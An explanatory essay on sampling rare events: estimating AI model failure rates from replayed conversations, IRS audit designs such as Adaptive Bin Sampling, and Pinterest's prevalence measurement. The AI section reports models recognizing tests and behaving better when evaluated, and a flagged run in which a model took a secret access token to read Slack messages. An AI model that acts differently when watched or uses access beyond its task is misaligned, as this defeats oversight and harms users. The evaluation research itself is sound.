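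| Source | Copy of the model judges it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (math competition problems) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

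The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was mainly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, as the math problems show. But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

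Suppose that, in a certain kind of situation, a model deceives the user 10% of the time when it takes the situation to be real and 1% of the time when it takes it to be a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, it will deceive the user in about 1.1% of them. If it also mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will deceive the user in about 9.6% of real situations, almost nine times the rate in tests.

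Reweighting cannot correct this error because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in the sample as it would in use. When that assumption is false, even the conditional failure rate is wrong. The error can also go in the other direction, since a model that thinks nothing is real may act carelessly. A targeted test may overstate a failure rate because its scenarios are unusually difficult, and understate it because the model behaves better than it would in use. Evaluators cannot tell which effect is larger without measuring both.

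### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. An untested agent with access to the live systems could also cause the harm that the researchers are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the result of each action. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's programming agent.

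To test how realistic the results were, the researchers showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Initially, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results, and read-only access to some online services. With these, the third model chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

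Later simulations were somewhat less convincing. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the simulated version won 42.6% of the time, although the judge was a newer model. The card compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of employees' past tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two models were equally likely to cause a flag, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. In one of the flagged Astra runs, the user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

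Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but Astra may also have had suspicions it did not write down, and the same card reports that its written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than Sol's did.

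Awareness of being evaluated was much more common in hand-built tests of Astra. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found it in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI has made one informal check of these simulations of agents. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real work with the new model showed an increase of similar size.

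### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat most of this work, because the conversations are private. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in those replies with the rates in real use.

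Simulations based on WildChat had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of some failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but a weak basis for choosing between similar models.

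Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at how well WildChat predicts different failures. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use, even though the conversations were written years before the problem existed. But the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents and tools than for the others. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

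Outside evaluators usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. It roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to spot without knowing what the model believed.

Sheahan and Carroll also used ordinary chats from WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging whether each reply contained any misbehavior. Eleven of these models also have results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating deliberately difficult conversations that test for serious misbehavior. The two rankings of those 11 models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that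 Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults instead of the rare and dangerous ones it is designed to find. If so, we can't learn much about the rare ones from either ranking.

### New failures and rare ones

Unlike the forecasts, the audit is meant to find failures that nobody has thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. They found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. Challenging Prompts could not have revealed it, because they cover only disallowed content and come from the mistakes of earlier models.

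This is a single example of a fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about. It shows that a representative sample can reveal a new failure mode, but it provides little evidence about how many the audit would miss. A simulation can also find a failure without accurately estimating how often it occurs. This one revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but its estimate of the rate in GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. A few cases are enough to discover a problem, even if the simulation produces far fewer of them than real use does.

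For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no new kinds of failure. They calculated how common a new kind could be and still go unnoticed, assuming that they would always notice a failure that occurred at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds. A failure with a rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, would occur 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and would have a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With ten kinds of failure at least this common, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The 0.00286% limit is nearly seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because that rule is based on the assumption that a single case is enough to notice a failure.

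Simulations before a release have used smaller samples. OpenAI does not expect them to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a failure with that rate occurs once on average and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. In a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, a failure must occur at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

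Even large samples can miss very rare failures. A disastrous failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling for such cases. OpenAI has also described LASER, a tool that uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating.

Neither approach can find a failure that old conversations never trigger. If a new model can do something that earlier models could not, people will start asking for it only after the release. No sample of past conversations will include those requests, so a company that wants to look for the failures they cause before the release has to write the requests itself.

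## Tax audits: collecting money and measuring evasion with one sample

A company can easily replay a conversation without troubling the person who wrote it, but a tax audit takes up an examiner's time and puts a taxpayer through an investigation. A tax authority therefore has good reason to want each audit both to recover unpaid tax and to help estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has mostly kept these purposes separate, using operational audits for the first and research audits for the second.

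For operational audits, the IRS looks for returns that probably understate the tax owed. One tool is the Discriminant Function, which scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax bill significantly. Examiners then focus on specific issues in each return they audit.

The IRS's National Research Program conducts research audits on a stratified random sample of individual returns, checking each one almost line by line. The results help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the gap at an average of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or about 15% of the tax owed. More than half of it, $278 billion, came from people who understated their income tax on returns they filed on time. The IRS estimates that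 part from the research audits.

Even the research sample needs reweighting, because it overrepresents some groups, such as people with high incomes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners corrected the returns in the 2014 sample by an average of $5,024. Weighting each return by the number of taxpayers it represented lowered the average to $1,218.

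Operational audits have no such weights, so the IRS did not use them to estimate the tax gap. It also fit the Discriminant Function to the research audits rather than the operational ones. The research audits therefore helped the IRS find evasion too. They showed what incorrect returns look like, including ones that the score would never have picked out.

### Two goals for the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS researchers, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure evasion. They call this the optimize-and-estimate problem. Each year an agency chooses a fixed number of returns to audit. It wants those audits to recover as much money as possible and to give an unbiased estimate of the average correction across all returns, including the ones it did not audit. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the sampling would equal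 the true value.

The agency learns the result only for the returns it audits. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler can learn what a machine pays only by playing it.

In greedy selection, the agency fits a model to past audits, uses it to predict the correction for every new return, and audits the returns with the highest predictions. Henderson and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it 500 pieces of information about each return. The agency estimates the average correction by averaging the model's predictions over all returns.

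This estimate can be badly wrong because the agency sees only some of the model's mistakes. An audit reveals the error when the model overestimates the evasion on a return, but when the model underestimates it, nobody audits the return and the error can persist for years.

With epsilon-greedy selection, the agency picks each return at random with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise takes the one with the highest remaining prediction. With 600 audits and an ε of 0.1, it chooses about 60 returns at random and 540 by prediction. The agency can still estimate the average correction by averaging the model's predictions, which should now be better for ordinary returns. It can also use the 60 random audits alone, which gives an unbiased estimate but ignores nine-tenths of the results. The second option is close to what the IRS does with its two separate programs.

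### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

Henderson and colleagues proposed a third method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, which uses every audit in an unbiased estimate. With a budget of 600 audits, it works as follows.

1. The agency predicts the correction for every return and audits those with the highest predictions. In the best settings, these greedy choices took up 80% of the budget, or 480 audits.
2. It turns each prediction into a risk score, for example with the formula exp(αr), where r is the prediction rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets the trade-off between money and precision. When α is 0.1, the highest possible score is only 1.1 times the lowest. When α is 5, it is 148 times the lowest.
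3. It groups the remaining returns into strata with similar scores.
4. For each of the other 120 audits, it picks a stratum with a probability proportional to the stratum's average score, then picks a return at random within it.
5. It divides each result by the return's selection probability. For a stratum with N returns that each draw picks with probability π, this is 120π/N. The 480 greedy choices were certain to enter the sample, so each counts once.

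Suppose the population is 10,000 returns, and the 9,520 that remain after the first step fall into three strata.

| Stratum | Returns | Average score | Audits, on average | Returns that each audit represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 2 | 12 | 667 |
| Medium risk | 1,200 | 6 | 36 | 33 |
| High risk | 320 | 12 | 72 | 4.4 |

A $10,000 error found in the low-risk stratum adds about $667 to the estimated average for all 10,000 returns. The same error adds about $4 in the high-risk stratum and $1 among the greedy choices. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what examiners happen to find in about a dozen low-risk returns.

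An agency that cared only about precision would do many more low-risk audits. If the standard deviation of corrections in each stratum were proportional to the stratum's score, Neyman allocation would assign about 71 audits to the low-risk stratum, 32 to the medium and 17 to the high. Adaptive Bin Sampling ignores the size of each stratum because it is also designed to recover money. The agency can give precision more weight by lowering α or by trimming, Henderson and colleagues' term for setting a minimum probability for every stratum.

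The strata and their probabilities stay fixed during each year's draws, so the agency can calculate every return's chance of selection. Many bandit methods do not allow this calculation. In a separate test on census data, the researchers estimated the selection probabilities for Thompson sampling, a method that chooses items using random draws from the model's uncertainty. They simulated each round of selection 1,000 times, and about 75% of the estimated probabilities were zero, which makes it impossible to reweight those items.

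### Replaying nine years of audits

The researchers compared the methods on returns for 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had audited for research, about 12,800 to 15,600 a year. They treated this sample as if it were the whole population. Examiners had already audited every return in it, so the researchers knew what any method would have found.

Each method chose 600 returns a year from a random 80% of that year's sample. Results arrived after a year's delay, so the choices for 2008 could use only the audits from 2006. Every method chose at random in the first two years because no audit results were available yet. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random subsets. They also capped the largest 1% of corrections and counted negative ones as zero, so that a few extreme returns would not dominate the results.

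In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate and spread is the standard deviation of the errors, both as a percentage of the true average correction. Total error combines the two. The optimistic method adds a bonus to uncertain predictions, so the agency audits some returns it knows little about.

| Method | Money recovered | Audits that found under $200 | Bias | Spread | Total error |
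|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| Optimistic | $42.4M | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for money | $41.5M | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from the model | $41.3M | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from random audits only | $41.3M | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for precision | $40.5M | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
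| Random | $12.7M | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% | 14.8% |

Every method that used predictions recovered more than three times as much as random selection. The differences among those methods are less certain, because their confidence intervals overlap. Greedy selection did surprisingly well, given that it includes no deliberate exploration after the first two years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the model and changes in the returns from year to year caused it to select many ordinary returns anyway.

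The amounts also don't account for differences in what audits cost. Complicated returns take longer to check, so the gain per hour of an examiner's time could be smaller than the gain per audit.

### Unbiased but imprecise

Henderson and colleagues conclude that an agency can get an unbiased estimate of evasion while giving up little revenue. Their results support this, but an unbiased estimate can still be far from the true amount in any given year.

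Total error measures how far off an estimate typically is, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared spread. Adaptive Bin Sampling has a total error of 25% to 31%, compared with 19% for greedy selection and 10% for epsilon-greedy selection with a model-based estimate. The paper's appendix gives slightly different totals but ranks the methods in the same order. An agency that wanted the most accurate estimate for a single year would choose epsilon-greedy selection with the model, which also recovered about as much money as Adaptive Bin Sampling.

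The results differ partly because the model uses results from all earlier years, while the Adaptive Bin estimate uses only the current year's audits. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a future version could also reuse earlier results.

The paper understates the loss of precision. It reports that Adaptive Bin Sampling can keep the variance to 1.7 times that of a random sample, but this number matches the ratio of the standard deviations, 24.5 to 14.7. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the true ratio is about 2.8. The number of audits needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so 600 audits with this method estimate the average correction about as precisely as 216 random ones.

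The paper makes the same mistake elsewhere, where it understates the method's advantage. It reports that Adaptive Bin Sampling reduces variance by 35% compared with using only the random audits from epsilon-greedy selection, but 35% is the reduction in the standard deviation, and the variance falls by 57%.

This second comparison is more relevant to an agency that insists on an unbiased estimate. Such an agency could also reduce the spread under epsilon-greedy selection by doing more random audits. Raising their share from 10% to 20% would lower the spread to 29.9%, but it would also lower the money recovered to $38.7 million, and Adaptive Bin Sampling would still be better on both counts. At 40%, the spread would be 20.6%, slightly better than with Adaptive Bin Sampling, but the agency would recover only $33.1 million. Using one sample for both purposes therefore works better than keeping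 separate random and greedy samples.

Adaptive Bin Sampling's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best of 480 combinations of settings for it, but the best of only eight for epsilon-greedy selection. They chose the settings using separate random subsets, but these came from the same audits as the final test.

### Why an agency may still insist on no bias

One reason to require an unbiased estimate is legal. Federal guidelines from 2018 called for "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, such as tax credits paid to people who do not qualify. Henderson and colleagues interpret "statistically valid" as unbiased. Guidelines from 2021 give agencies more discretion, but the researchers report that the IRS still prioritizes unbiased estimates.

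Another reason is that an agency can estimate the spread of its estimates from its own sample, but not their bias. Henderson and colleagues knew that the greedy estimate was off by 16% only because they already had the audit results for every return. The IRS would need a separate random sample to measure the bias. A bias of 6% in past data is also a poor guide to the bias after a new tax law creates a kind of evasion that the model has never seen. Neyman made much the same objection to choosing Italian districts by judgment.

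More audits reliably reduce the spread of the estimates but may leave the bias unchanged. Suppose the model-based estimate from epsilon-greedy selection always had a bias of 6.1%, while the spread of both methods shrank with the square root of the number of audits. Adaptive Bin Sampling would become more accurate than epsilon-greedy selection at about 8,800 audits a year. Averaging Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates over 15 years of 600 audits a year would have about the same effect. In practice, more audits would probably also improve the model, so Adaptive Bin Sampling could need more than 8,800 audits a year to become the more accurate method.

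A constant bias matters less if the agency only wants to know whether evasion is rising or falling. If every year's estimate is 6% too high, comparisons between years are still right. OpenAI can likewise compare two simulated failure rates that are both too low. But the agency refits its model every year, so the bias could change.

Epsilon-greedy selection did less well in the test on census data, where the task was to find people with high incomes while estimating the average income. The model-based estimate again had a lower total error, about 13% compared with 26% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. But with 20% or 40% of its choices random, epsilon-greedy selection scored only about 55% to 70% as high as Adaptive Bin Sampling at finding people with high incomes. An agency cannot assume that the method with the more accurate estimate will recover as much money as the other.

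### Auditing people who did nothing wrong

A random sample of tax returns includes many from honest and careful people. In the experiment, 53% of randomly selected audits found less than $200, compared with about 38% of those selected by Adaptive Bin Sampling. With 600 audits a year, about 90 fewer people would go through an audit that finds so little.

Critics object that random audits burden people who have obeyed the law when the IRS could be pursuing known kinds of evasion. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Lawsky about compensating audited taxpayers. They note that people may see an audit that changes nothing as unfair, and cite evidence that such audits can make people less compliant afterward. The objection is stronger for research audits because they are so thorough and the person audited doesn't benefit from a better estimate of the tax gap.

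Few people face this burden in any year. The 2014 research sample contained about 14,400 of 143 million returns, or roughly one in 10,000. Honest people also face targeted audits, more than a third of which found almost nothing in the experiment. Without random audits, the IRS would struggle to discover whether its model was wrongly singling out some group. People who know they will never face an audit may also stop complying. Henderson and colleagues point out that a minimum selection probability helps prevent this, although they did not try to measure deterrence and describe the evidence on it as mixed.

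The choice of method also affects which groups face audits. The methods that recovered more money tended to select people with higher incomes. The optimistic method audited people with incomes above $1 million especially often, but this did not recover more money. The model's predictions were less certain for this group, and the method is more likely to select people whose predictions are uncertain.

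### A smaller research sample

The IRS has sharply reduced its research audits. According to GAO, the annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2017. It rose to 8,000 for 2019, fell to 1,500 for 2020, and returned to 4,000 for 2021, where officials expected it to stay.

Since 2020, the IRS has used a selection process that combines measuring evasion with finding it. A model predicts the risk and size of errors on each return. The IRS then groups returns by how much it might learn from them about new or rarely seen kinds of noncompliance, and draws 1,500 at random from within the groups. Every return has some chance of being in this first sample. The IRS chooses another 2,500 from the remaining returns, favoring those where it expects an audit to change the tax bill substantially.

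If the new design were as efficient as the old one, reducing the sample from 14,200 to 4,000 would nearly double the standard error. Officials told GAO that the tax gap estimate will become more uncertain. Estimates for smaller groups lose more precision. The research sample used to include more than 2,500 people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low incomes, and now includes fewer than 500, so the standard error for that group would more than double.

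To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is looking for ways to combine research and operational audits in its estimates. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration suggested a related change for finding evasion. The experiment by Henderson and colleagues supports using targeted audits for that purpose. Models trained only on random audits recovered $1.3 million to $6.2 million less over the nine years than models trained on all audits.

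### Evasion that examiners miss

Examiners miss some evasion, and neither a larger sample nor a better design can correct for that. Examiners play the same role as graders in an evaluation, and some find more than others. The IRS therefore estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found and adjusts the results up to that level. GAO reports that this adjustment increased the estimate of individual underreporting for 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion.

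This 92% increase is much larger than any of the errors in the experiment, which treated the examiners' findings as the truth. The adjustment may also be too low, because comparing examiners cannot reveal a kind of evasion that they all miss. In one pilot using returns that reported more than $30 million of income, specialists in the affairs of very wealthy people identified different potential problems than the usual research examiners did. The adjustment could instead be too high if some examiners wrongly record violations, since it can spread their mistakes to other results.

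A smaller sample also makes this adjustment harder. The method generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income, and fewer examiners will reach that number in a sample of 4,000 returns a year.

### Old audits and a missing update

The IRS has not yet shown how well the new selection process works. By October 2024, it had written a plan to evaluate the process but was still developing part of it, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. By May 2025, other priorities had led the IRS to pause work on a procedure for validating the models.

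The IRS's latest tax gap figure is a projection of $696 billion for 2022 (IRS, 2024). The agency also announced that the share of tax people paid voluntarily and on time had remained steady. But Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projection relies on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The IRS adjusted those results to match the returns filed for 2022. It had no research audits from that year to show whether people had become more or less honest, so the steady rate is largely an assumption.

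An update was due in the fall of 2025. It had not appeared by November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The $606 billion in the title is the part of the 2022 gap that the IRS expects never to collect. The head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, has questioned the usefulness of the estimates and is reviewing how much of the gap the agency could realistically address. Johnson, who set up the IRS's current research program on the subject, argues that a review should not delay scheduled releases.

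The IRS lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025, and that revenue from audits fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion. The fall in revenue does not show whether evasion has changed, because fewer audits usually recover less money even if taxpayers behave as before. Auditing a random sample of recent returns could show whether evasion has changed.

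The cuts may also make evasion harder to find. IRS officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expect fewer audits to leave them without enough results to train or update selection models, especially after changes in tax law. The agency's research division has also lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff.

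## Measuring how much harmful content people see on Pinterest

Pinterest is a website and app for sharing and saving images. It checks tens of thousands of items a day, while a tax authority can afford only a few thousand research audits a year, because a language model does most of Pinterest's checking. Dobi and colleagues, who work for the company, describe how it uses one daily sample per policy to estimate the share of views that went to content violating that policy. This share is the prevalence of violations in a target population of individual views, so each item counts once per view. Facebook (2019) compared its version of this measure to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

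The rates can be very low. Facebook estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Platforms also count user reports. Reports help find violations because each one points to a specific item, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how much harmful content people see. Many people never report anything, people who look for forbidden content have no reason to report it, and rare harms produce too few reports to show a trend. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

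The number of reports can also change when the content does not. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pinterest redesigned the icon that people click to hide or report an item. The share of views going to each of two content categories did not change significantly, but reports could still have risen if the new icon had been easier to notice.

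### Weighting by views and risk

Each day, the system gives every item that received at least one view a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the item's number of views and s is its risk score, which comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The company chooses the other three values. An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items.

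The power ν (nu) controls how much an item's views affect its chance of selection. When ν is 0, an item with one view is as likely to enter the sample as an item with a million. When ν is 1, the chance of selection is proportional to views. Values in between reduce the influence of a few hugely popular items.

The power γ (gamma) does the same for risk. When γ is 0, the score has no effect. When γ is 1, doubling the score roughly doubles the chance of selection, and when γ is 2, doubling it roughly quadruples the chance.

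The floor ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that gives even items with a risk score of zero a chance of being selected, which reweighting requires. New items may not have a score yet, so the system gives them a typical one, such as the day's median.

Pinterest sets both powers to 1. The score affects only which items the system selects, and the language model decides separately whether each one violates the policy. When Xu and colleagues weighted by views alone, about 80% of the sample had scores in the lowest tenth of the range, and each tenth above 0.3 contained about 2%. Weighting by both views and risk put at least 7% of the sample in every tenth.

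### From the sample to a rate

To correct for the unequal chances, the system uses the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943. It divides each drawn item's value by the item's chance of selection on a single draw, p. The Horvitz–Thompson method instead uses the chance that the item enters the sample at all. With Y equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is:

sum of (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ sum of (C ÷ p)

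Both sums are over the drawn items. Divided by the number of draws, the numerator estimates the number of views of violating content, and the denominator estimates the total number of views. The number of draws cancels out in the ratio.

Suppose a tiny platform has three items, both powers are 1, and the floor is small enough to ignore.

| Item | Views | Risk score | Weight | Chance per draw | Violation? | Views ÷ chance |
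|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.1 | 600 | 0.3 | No | 20,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.2 | No | 10,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | Yes | 4,000 |

The most likely result of three draws is item A once and item C twice. Two-thirds of this sample violates the policy. The numerator of the formula is 0 + 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,000 and the denominator is 20,000 + 4,000 + 4,000 = 28,000, so the estimated prevalence is 29%. The true prevalence is 2,000 of 10,000 views, or 20%.

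Part of this error is chance, but dividing one estimate by another also creates a bias in small samples. The formula gives about 30% when averaged over all possible results of three draws. With 1,000 draws, the bias would be about 0.02 percentage points. When Pinterest knows the number of views from its logs, it can use that number instead of estimating it, which removes the bias.

Item C has five times the score of item A, so the correction counts it a fifth as much when it is drawn, as the last column of the table shows. A violation with a low risk score therefore moves the estimate much more than one with a high score.

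### Too much weight on risk

Over a year of daily runs, risk-weighted samples contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations in three policy areas as labeled samples of the same size weighted by views alone. This makes violations easier to find, but the estimate does not become more precise by the same factor, because risky items count for less after reweighting.

Dobi and colleagues measured the gain in precision by simulating 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which were violations. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 items at each setting. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, roughly as much as collecting 3.4 times as many labels would have. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%.

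When γ was 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as when γ was 1, even though a fifth of the sample consisted of violations. It was more than 50% wider than if the researchers had ignored the risk score. Suppose two violations have the same ratio of views to exposure weight, but one has a risk score of 0.3 and the other 0.9. The lower-scored violation counts three times as much in the estimate when γ is 1 and 81 times as much when γ is 4, so a few violations with low scores can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual one. The paper recommends the lowest γ that puts enough violations in the sample.

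The researchers also made the risk score worse at separating violations from other content. With γ at 1, this widened the interval by 27% in a moderate case and 63% in a severe one, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Even in the severe case, the interval was slightly narrower than it was without risk weighting.

Outsiders can check this simulation but not the production results, because Pinterest keeps its absolute violation rates confidential. The published figures suggest that some violations are not especially rare. In one policy area, the company labels 10,000 items a day and can detect a 5% relative week-to-week change. By the paper's formula, this requires a daily interval that extends about 6.6% of the rate in either direction. Even under ideal conditions, the daily sample would need about 800 violations, or 8% of its items, to be that precise. Risk weighting made violations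 10.8 times as common in the sample as in views, so they would make up at least about 0.75% of views.

### False positives at low rates

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) also proposed importance sampling for policy violations, but assumed that the human labels were always right. When violations are rare, even a very accurate grader's errors can distort the estimated rate more than sampling error does.

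Suppose 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the grader catches 90% of those views but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating content, and the grader catches 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 999,000. The measured rate is therefore 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged views are false positives.

Missing violations can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives can make it many times too high if violations are rare enough. If the grader in the example caught only half of the violations, the measured rate would still be 50% too high.

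Labeling more items would not fix this. In another of Pinterest's policy areas, 50,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 6% weekly change, which implies a daily interval of about ±8%. The grader's errors in the example have a much larger effect, making the estimated rate 90% too high.

The errors can also create false trends or hide real ones. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, the measured rate would rise by about 11% with no change in what people saw. If the true prevalence doubled instead, the measured rate would rise by only 47%. Pinterest doesn't trust a sudden increase until it has labeled the same items again and experts have reviewed the flagged items that affect the estimate most.

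A company that changes its grader faces the same problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports will reflect this. To separate a real trend from the effect of the new method, Meta would need to apply both methods to the same sample.

At Pinterest, experts usually find that false positives are borderline content, so a rate that includes them may still reflect content users dislike. The company counts them as errors anyway because the rate is meant to measure violations of the written policy.

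### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Evaluators can correct for these errors in the same way as for a red team's grader. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the grader catches a share r of violations and has a false-positive rate of f, then:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.0019 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.1%. For a rare violation, the correction usually lowers the rate because most errors are false positives. For something common, it can raise the rate. In Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, a measured rate of 56.4% became 66.6% because the language model missed more cases than it wrongly flagged.

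The correction depends on accurate estimates of r and f, and measuring a tiny false-positive rate takes many items because false positives are so rare. In the Pinterest example, people would have to check more than 100,000 items that do not violate the policy to reduce the corrected rate's standard error to a tenth of the true rate.

Medical studies face the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the test's validation study included only 32 women without HIV. The formula can give a negative rate if the estimate of f is higher than the measured rate.

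Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors the grader's errors. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the language model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. Following this rule can still require a lot of human review. For example, if the measured rate is 0.1%, the rule of three implies that it takes about 30,000 checks without a false positive to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%.

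Checking the items that the grader flagged takes much less work. In the example, 47% of flagged views are real violations. Reviewing 400 flagged views, chosen with equal probability, would estimate that share with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying the measured rate by the share removes the false positives without an estimate of f. The result still omits violations that the grader missed, so the company would also need to estimate r.

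### Where to measure the grader's errors

Pinterest uses a set of items carefully labeled by experts to compare graders and improve their instructions. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, explain that this set deliberately contains many rare and borderline cases. On its adult-content items, one language model's false-positive rate was 57 percentage points higher than that of a single human reviewer. A false-positive rate measured on this set may help engineers choose a grader, but it would be useless in the correction, because subtracting more than 57% from a measured rate of 0.19% gives a negative rate, which is impossible.

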